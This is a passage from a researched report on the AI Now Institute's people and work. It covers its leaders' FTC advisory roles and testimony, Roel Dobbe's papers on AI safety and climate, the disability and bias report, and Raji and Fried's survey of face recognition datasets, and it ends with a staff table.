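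This is a reasonable answer to the charge about decisions, but the complaint about recruitment is stronger. Khan confirmed that the FTC had not advertised the positions and had approached people whose expertise it already knew about. The agency agreed to write clearer procedures.

Neither the senators' letter nor Khan's answers to their questions singles out AI Now, but Fox News did in 2023. It reported that Calcaño and Mathur had also advised the FTC, and that everyone then on the institute's team page had done so at some point. It also reported that AI Now shared donors with other groups whose staff had joined the agency, and that the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric information about a month after an AI Now report called for stricter rules. The timing proves little, since a federal agency would normally need more than a month to prepare such a statement. The concentration of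 advisers from one small institute is a stronger point. The FTC refused to comment, and AI Now did not respond.

Kak's term ended in 2022. West's AI Now Institute biography confirms she completed hers but gives no date. The revised job description does not prove she was still at the FTC in August 2022, because the agency supplied amended descriptions for all its consultants, some of whom may already have left. The strategy group later disbanded.

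### Running the independent institute

Kak and West probably began sharing the executive director title between October 2023 and July 2024. InfluenceWatch lists Kak as co-executive director from September 2022, but AI Now Institute's *AI Now's Testimony on Data Minimization* still calls her "Executive Director" in October 2023. West became managing director after the FTC, according to *Sarah Myers West*, a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kak was co-executive director by July 2024, when she testified to the Senate Commerce Committee.

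Both now often appear before legislators. In May 2025 Kak testified to a House committee against a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and that September she spoke before the UN General Assembly on AI governance, according to the AI Now Institute. On 11 June 2026 West testified before the Senate Banking Committee alongside witnesses from a technology trade association and two think tanks. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarises her main point, which was that the AI industry puts the US economy and the public at risk whether or not there is an AI bubble.

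In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle US states' claims that it had designed addictive products it knew harmed children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak called the settlement the least the company could do. She argued that fines and lawsuits come after the damage, and wanted rules aimed at "the root cause of the business model".

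The main change since the NYU period is that Kak and West now write mostly about the economic power of technology companies, whereas in 2019 and 2020 they wrote about bias, hiring and particular technologies. In their April 2023 report, *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, they called for firms to show that their products do no harm, for tougher competition enforcement and for limits on data collection. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* continued the argument in 2025. West and colleagues had already written in 2019 that the diversity problem was "most fundamentally" about power. Their proposed remedies have changed more than their interest in power. In 2019 West recommended independent audits of AI systems, but the 2023 report, in InfluenceWatch's summary, called for stronger measures than audits.

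The institute has also moved into local politics. In December 2025 it held a panel on using policy to stop the expansion of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In September 2026 it was advertising for a researcher with expertise in land use.

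## Postdoctoral researchers, research leads and technology fellows

AI Now's postdoctoral researchers in 2018 included West and Roel Dobbe, who joined that year with a new doctorate in engineering. Joy Lisi Rankin, a historian of computing, was at the institute by late 2019 and led one of its research programmes. There is less evidence about most of their colleagues, often only a name on a title page.

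### Roel Dobbe

Dobbe studied mechanical and then control engineering at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He did his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley from 2013 to 2018. In 2016 he worked as a data scientist at C3 IoT, a Silicon Valley company that sold machine learning products to energy firms. TU Delft describes him as "an inaugural postdoc" at AI Now from 2018 to 2020.

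His main theoretical paper of these years asks what it means to call an AI system safe. In November 2019 Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, examined a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The ACLU had loaded public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched for matches with members of Congress. The software produced false matches, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a high-risk task. (The threshold is how sure the software must be before it reports a match, so a low one lets through more mistakes.)

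Dobbe and colleagues thought the two sides used different standards of safety. Amazon considered the product safe if it worked for customers who used it as designed. The ACLU was concerned about members of the public, who had not consented to its use. More testing could not show which standard should come first.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) published a fuller version under the same title. They thanked Richardson and Elizabeth Kaziunas for comments, but the paper gives Dobbe's affiliation as Delft, so it is not an AI Now work. This version treats "safe" as a vague word in the philosophical sense, like "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no particular grain seems to mark the point where it stops being a heap. Philosophers explain this in several ways, and Dobbe and colleagues matched three of the explanations to approaches in AI research.

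Epistemicists believe that an exact boundary exists but that we don't know where it is. Applied to human values, this encourages researchers to collect more data and have the system learn people's preferences from their behaviour. But some behaviour is hard to observe, and doing so may require surveillance. Others believe that nothing in the world fixes the boundary and that no single scheme could cover all human values. Critics of AI who think this way tend to reject systems such as face recognition outright, which leaves open what a better system would look like. On a third view, the boundary is wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it. Dobbe and colleagues connected this view to research on fairness, which has produced many competing mathematical definitions, and objected that someone still has to choose among them.

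Their alternative comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, in Chang's sense, two options matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they are not equal either. One person can settle such a choice by deciding what to stand for. An AI system affects many people with different interests and unequal power, so the choice becomes political, and developers should not make it alone. Dobbe and colleagues identified four points where it comes up:

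- **Defining the problem:** whether to include more of the affected people or to reach a workable decision.
- **Choosing what the model represents:** whether to leave out something important or to include something in a distorted form.
- **Testing:** how to balance checks against the written specification with checks of how the system behaves in use. (They attach the engineers' question "was the right system built?" to the first kind of check, though it normally goes with the second.)
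- **Putting the system into use:** whether people can leave it, and whether they can object and be heard if they stay.

They wanted channels for dissent at each point, because an objection is evidence that the specification may be wrong. If people still disagreed, not building the system should remain an option.

The argument is persuasive on the limits of measurement but weak on enforcement. A company that expects to profit from a system has little reason to abandon it over a disagreement, and the framework gives nobody the power to force it to. Dobbe and colleagues accepted that oversight would need "teeth" but left the practical details to later work. Reisman and colleagues had been more specific in 2018, proposing that objectors could go to court.

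AI Now published *AI and Climate Change*, an essay Dobbe and Whittaker wrote after workers from 12 technology companies joined the global climate strike of September 2019. The institute dates it to 17 October. They cited an estimate that the technology sector would produce 3.0–3.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, with data centres responsible for 45% of that share. If data traffic and storage kept growing exponentially, the sector's share could reach 14% by 2040.

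These numbers are uncertain, as Dobbe and Whittaker partly acknowledged. Companies published so little that the researchers behind the estimate had to work out data centres' 2018 energy use from 2008 data. Another figure in the essay, 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for training one language model, is misleading without context. It comes from an extreme case in which software searched through many possible designs, and an ordinary training run at the time produced far less.

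The poor quality of the data supports the essay's first recommendation, that regulators should make companies disclose their energy use and emissions. Dobbe and Whittaker also wanted total emissions reported, not just efficiency, because a more efficient service can attract extra use that reduces the savings. In a simulation of ride-sharing in Paris, this effect cancelled 68–77% of the expected cut in carbon dioxide.

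They also called for limits on the use of AI to find and extract fossil fuels. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all marketing AI to oil and gas companies, and so was C3 IoT, which had started out in renewable energy. The essay does not mention that Dobbe had worked at C3 IoT.

Dobbe is now an assistant professor at TU Delft, where he directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. PublicSpaces' *Roel Dobbe*, a conference page with a 2026 entry, still gives that rank and lists him as a board member of PublicSpaces, a Dutch foundation that promotes a less commercial internet. According to CPDP's *Roel Dobbe*, a conference biography, his results informed the European Union's AI Act and the Dutch algorithm watchdog, though the biography gives no details. He has also returned to the problem of learning values from people, with a June 2025 paper, listed in the bibliography *Roel Dobbe*, on the limits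 of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output.

### Joy Lisi Rankin and the history of computing

Rankin's book *A People's History of Computing in the United States* came out in 2018. Her undated author biography from Penguin Random House, *Joy Lisi Rankin*, confirms that she led AI Now's programme on gender, race and power. She had worked in technology and education for over a decade and had consulted on two documentaries about computing history, *The Birth of BASIC* and *The Queen of Code*. The biography does not give her degrees or her dates at AI Now.

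The programme began before its first report, *Discriminating Systems*, came out in April 2019. West and colleagues wrote that report without Rankin. Shortly before it came out, the AI Now Institute said in a post titled *Gender, Race and Power* that it had spent the past year examining "political and historical intersections". The post's suggested reading included a study of women in computer science at MIT and Sara Ahmed's book on diversity in universities.

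In an essay for AI Now, Rankin discussed the mathematician Gertrude Blanch, who led the Mathematical Tables Project in the 1930s. Nearly 450 people on the project calculated logarithms and other values for the US government, the military, finance and science. Blanch had a doctorate from Cornell, but her name did not appear on the papers she wrote. For most of her time on the project, her male supervisor, Arnold Lowan, received the credit.

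Someone who relied on the published papers would conclude that Blanch had contributed little. That matters for the industry's "pipeline" excuse, because a shortage of women in the record can reflect who received credit as well as who had the skills. One case from the 1930s cannot show how much this explains hiring at AI companies today, but the low-profile work behind AI products is a modern parallel. In the 2018 annual report, Whittaker and colleagues had asked for an account of the people who moderate content and create training data, many of them in developing countries.

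### Disability, Bias, and AI

Rankin also co-wrote *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) with ten others. The report grew out of a workshop that AI Now held with Microsoft and the NYU Center for Disability Studies on 28 March 2019, where disability scholars met AI developers and computer science researchers. AI Now published it on 20 November. Four of the eleven co-authors were from AI Now (Whittaker, Kaziunas, Rankin and West), and one was from Microsoft Research.

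A typical fairness test divides people by a single trait, such as skin colour, and checks whether a system works equally well for each group. Whittaker and colleagues argued that disability does not fit this method. Disability covers conditions as different as asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Some are rare, many are invisible, and some come and go within a day. A single "disabled" category would hide these differences, while a separate category for every condition would often contain too few people to test.

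According to the "social model" used in disability studies, people are disabled by environments and attitudes, not just by their bodies. Someone may be disabled in one setting and not in another, which a fixed label in a dataset cannot capture. The labels also change over time. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed homosexuality as a disorder from 1952 until 1973, when protests led to its removal. Software built on the old categories could have made them harder to change.

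Collecting more data about disabled people may not work as a remedy, and it can mean more surveillance. Jutta Treviranus, a scholar of inclusive design, tested several AI models for guiding self-driving cars on footage of a friend who often pushes her wheelchair backwards. All of them would have run her over. Developers told Treviranus that the models were still immature. When she tested the improved models, they would still have run her friend over, but with greater confidence, presumably because they had been trained on more wheelchairs that moved forwards.

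Whittaker and colleagues concluded that no amount of additional data could solve this problem. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Treviranus was guessing at the cause, and footage of people moving backwards might well have fixed this particular error. The example does show that a larger dataset can make a system worse for unusual people if most of the new examples are typical.

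Their employment examples are stronger because the rule itself causes the harm. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rejected some disabled workers because they were slower than average, which employers treated as a sign of spam. HireVue sold software that assessed job applicants partly by their facial movements and tone of voice, which can differ in people who are deaf or have had a stroke. Adding more disabled people to the training data would not settle the more basic question of whether competence can be judged from a face. Whittaker and colleagues found no scientific evidence that it can.

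The kind of audit that Reisman and colleagues had proposed was meant to catch harms that show up only across a group, but some disabled people belong to groups too small or varied for harms to be detected this way. Whittaker and colleagues wanted disabled people to help set the terms of such work, including whether a system should exist.

### Kaziunas, Dryer, McElroy and the later arrivals

*Disability, Bias, and AI* is Elizabeth Kaziunas's most distinctive work for the institute. She also co-authored the 2018 and 2019 annual reports, but none of the three publications lists her job title.

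Theodora Dryer's main documented work for AI Now is the 100-page 2019 annual report, which Crawford and colleagues released on 12 December. The report covered face and emotion recognition, software that manages workers, and AI's effect on the climate, and made 12 recommendations. Kak thanked Dryer as a colleague in September 2020.

Erin McElroy's only documented AI Now work is also the 2019 report. In it, Crawford and colleagues gave particular attention to people resisting AI, including tenants who opposed face recognition in their housing and students who protested technology companies' contracts with border agencies. They did not identify who wrote which part, so McElroy's specific contribution is unclear.

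Noopur Raval was working with Kak on *A New AI Lexicon* in January 2021, so she probably held a post at AI Now, but her title and dates are undocumented. There is no comparable evidence that Nantina Vgontzas held a post there in 2020 or 2021.

### Technology fellows and the survey of face datasets

Deborah Raji's technical post is the best documented. According to her CV, she was a technology fellow from October 2019 to October 2020 and worked on face recognition and AI accountability. She finished a bachelor's degree in engineering at the University of Toronto in 2019. She was also a student researcher at Google until November 2019 and a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group, until January 2020, so not everything she wrote in this period can be credited to AI Now.

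She had also worked with Joy Buolamwini on a 2019 study of whether publicly naming companies with biased products led them to improve. After AI Now, Raji spent a year at the Algorithmic Justice League and then worked on tools for auditing AI at the Mozilla Foundation until 2025. She began a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2021 and expected to finish in 2026.

Genevieve Fried signed AI Now's 2018 and 2019 reports. She and Raji published their survey *About Face* (2021) after Raji's fellowship had ended, and it is best treated as their own work rather than AI Now's. They wanted to know why face recognition did so well in academic tests and so badly in real-world use. They examined 133 datasets of ordinary still photographs, all created between 1976 and 2019 and available online. They divided the history into four periods, separated by three turning points: a large US government-funded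 collection in 1996, the first major collection taken from the web in 2007, and Facebook's DeepFace system in 2014.

| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

Altogether, Raji and Fried counted 145,143,610 images of 17,733,157 people. One collection, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accounts for 14.4 million of those people. The total probably includes some people more than once, since several datasets used pictures of celebrities.

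Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The periods add up to 120 datasets, not 133, and the overall average of 1,262,118 images per dataset is correct only if the total is divided by 115. The average number of people after 2014 must exclude the NIST collection, which alone would raise it to 320,000. These problems don't change the main finding that datasets became far larger after 2014.

Consent became rarer as the datasets grew. Early researchers organised photo shoots, and their papers often recorded that the subjects had agreed to take part. Later researchers took pictures from search engines, Flickr and surveillance cameras, often without asking. One group searched for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add children to a dataset of mostly adults. Some labels were also dubious, such as "attractive" and "chubby" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

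Raji and Fried contrasted a 0.2% failure rate in NIST's tests with eight trials in London in which 96% of the people the software identified as suspects were the wrong people. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Software that seldom makes a mistake about any one face can still produce mostly false alarms if hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted. But the police have to deal with those false alarms, and they cannot work out from a laboratory score how many to expect.

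When researchers criticised Rekognition's accuracy on some groups, Amazon retested the software at a higher confidence threshold and reported better results. In their survey, Raji and Fried pointed out that Amazon's police customers were using the much lower default. Dobbe and colleagues were right that the two sides had different ideas of safety, but part of the dispute was the factual question of which threshold the police used.

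Raji and Fried recommended standard documentation for datasets and models, and evaluations that account for where a system will operate. They also wanted evaluators to consider whether a system should be released at all.

Varoon Mathur signed the 2018 and 2019 reports and attended the disability workshop. The AI Now Institute has since listed Mathur as a "frequent contributor", along with Richardson. Ben Green signed only the 2019 report. In their 2019 paper, Dobbe and colleagues quoted Green's argument that for data scientists "to remain apolitical is itself a political stance". That line comes from *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), which predates Green's first documented work for AI Now.

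Research assistants are the hardest to trace. Gretchen Krueger assisted with the 2018 report and helped organise the disability workshop with Alejandro Calcaño Bertorelli.

In the table, "not documented" means only that the sources cited above do not give the information. Other records may well do so.

| Name | AI Now post | Dates at AI Now | Main work | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roel Dobbe | Postdoctoral researcher | 2018–2020 | *AI and Climate Change*; *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* | Assistant professor, TU Delft |
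| Joy Lisi Rankin | Lead, gender, race and power programme | There by November 2019 | *Disability, Bias, and AI* | not documented |
| Elizabeth Kaziunas | not documented | There by December 2018, until at least December 2019 | *Disability, Bias, and AI* | not documented |
| Theodora Dryer | not documented | There by December 2019 | *AI Now 2019 Report* | not documented |
| Erin McElroy | not documented | There by December 2019 | *AI Now 2019 Report* | not documented |
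| Noopur Raval | not documented | There in January 2021 | *A New AI Lexicon* | not documented |
| Nantina Vgontzas | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Varoon Mathur | not documented | There by December 2018, until at least December 2019 | *AI Now 2018 Report* and *AI Now 2019 Report* | not documented |
| Genevieve Fried | not documented | There by December 2018, until at least December 2019 | *About Face* | not documented |
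| Deborah Raji | Technology fellow | October 2019–October 2020 | *About Face* | Doctorate at Berkeley, due to finish in 2026 |
| Ben Green | not documented | There by December 2019 | *AI Now 2019 Report* | not documented |
| Gretchen Krueger | Research assistant | There in December 2018 | Research for *AI Now Report 2018* | not documented |
| Alex Campolo | Research assistant | There in December 2018 | *AI Now 2017 Report* | not documented |
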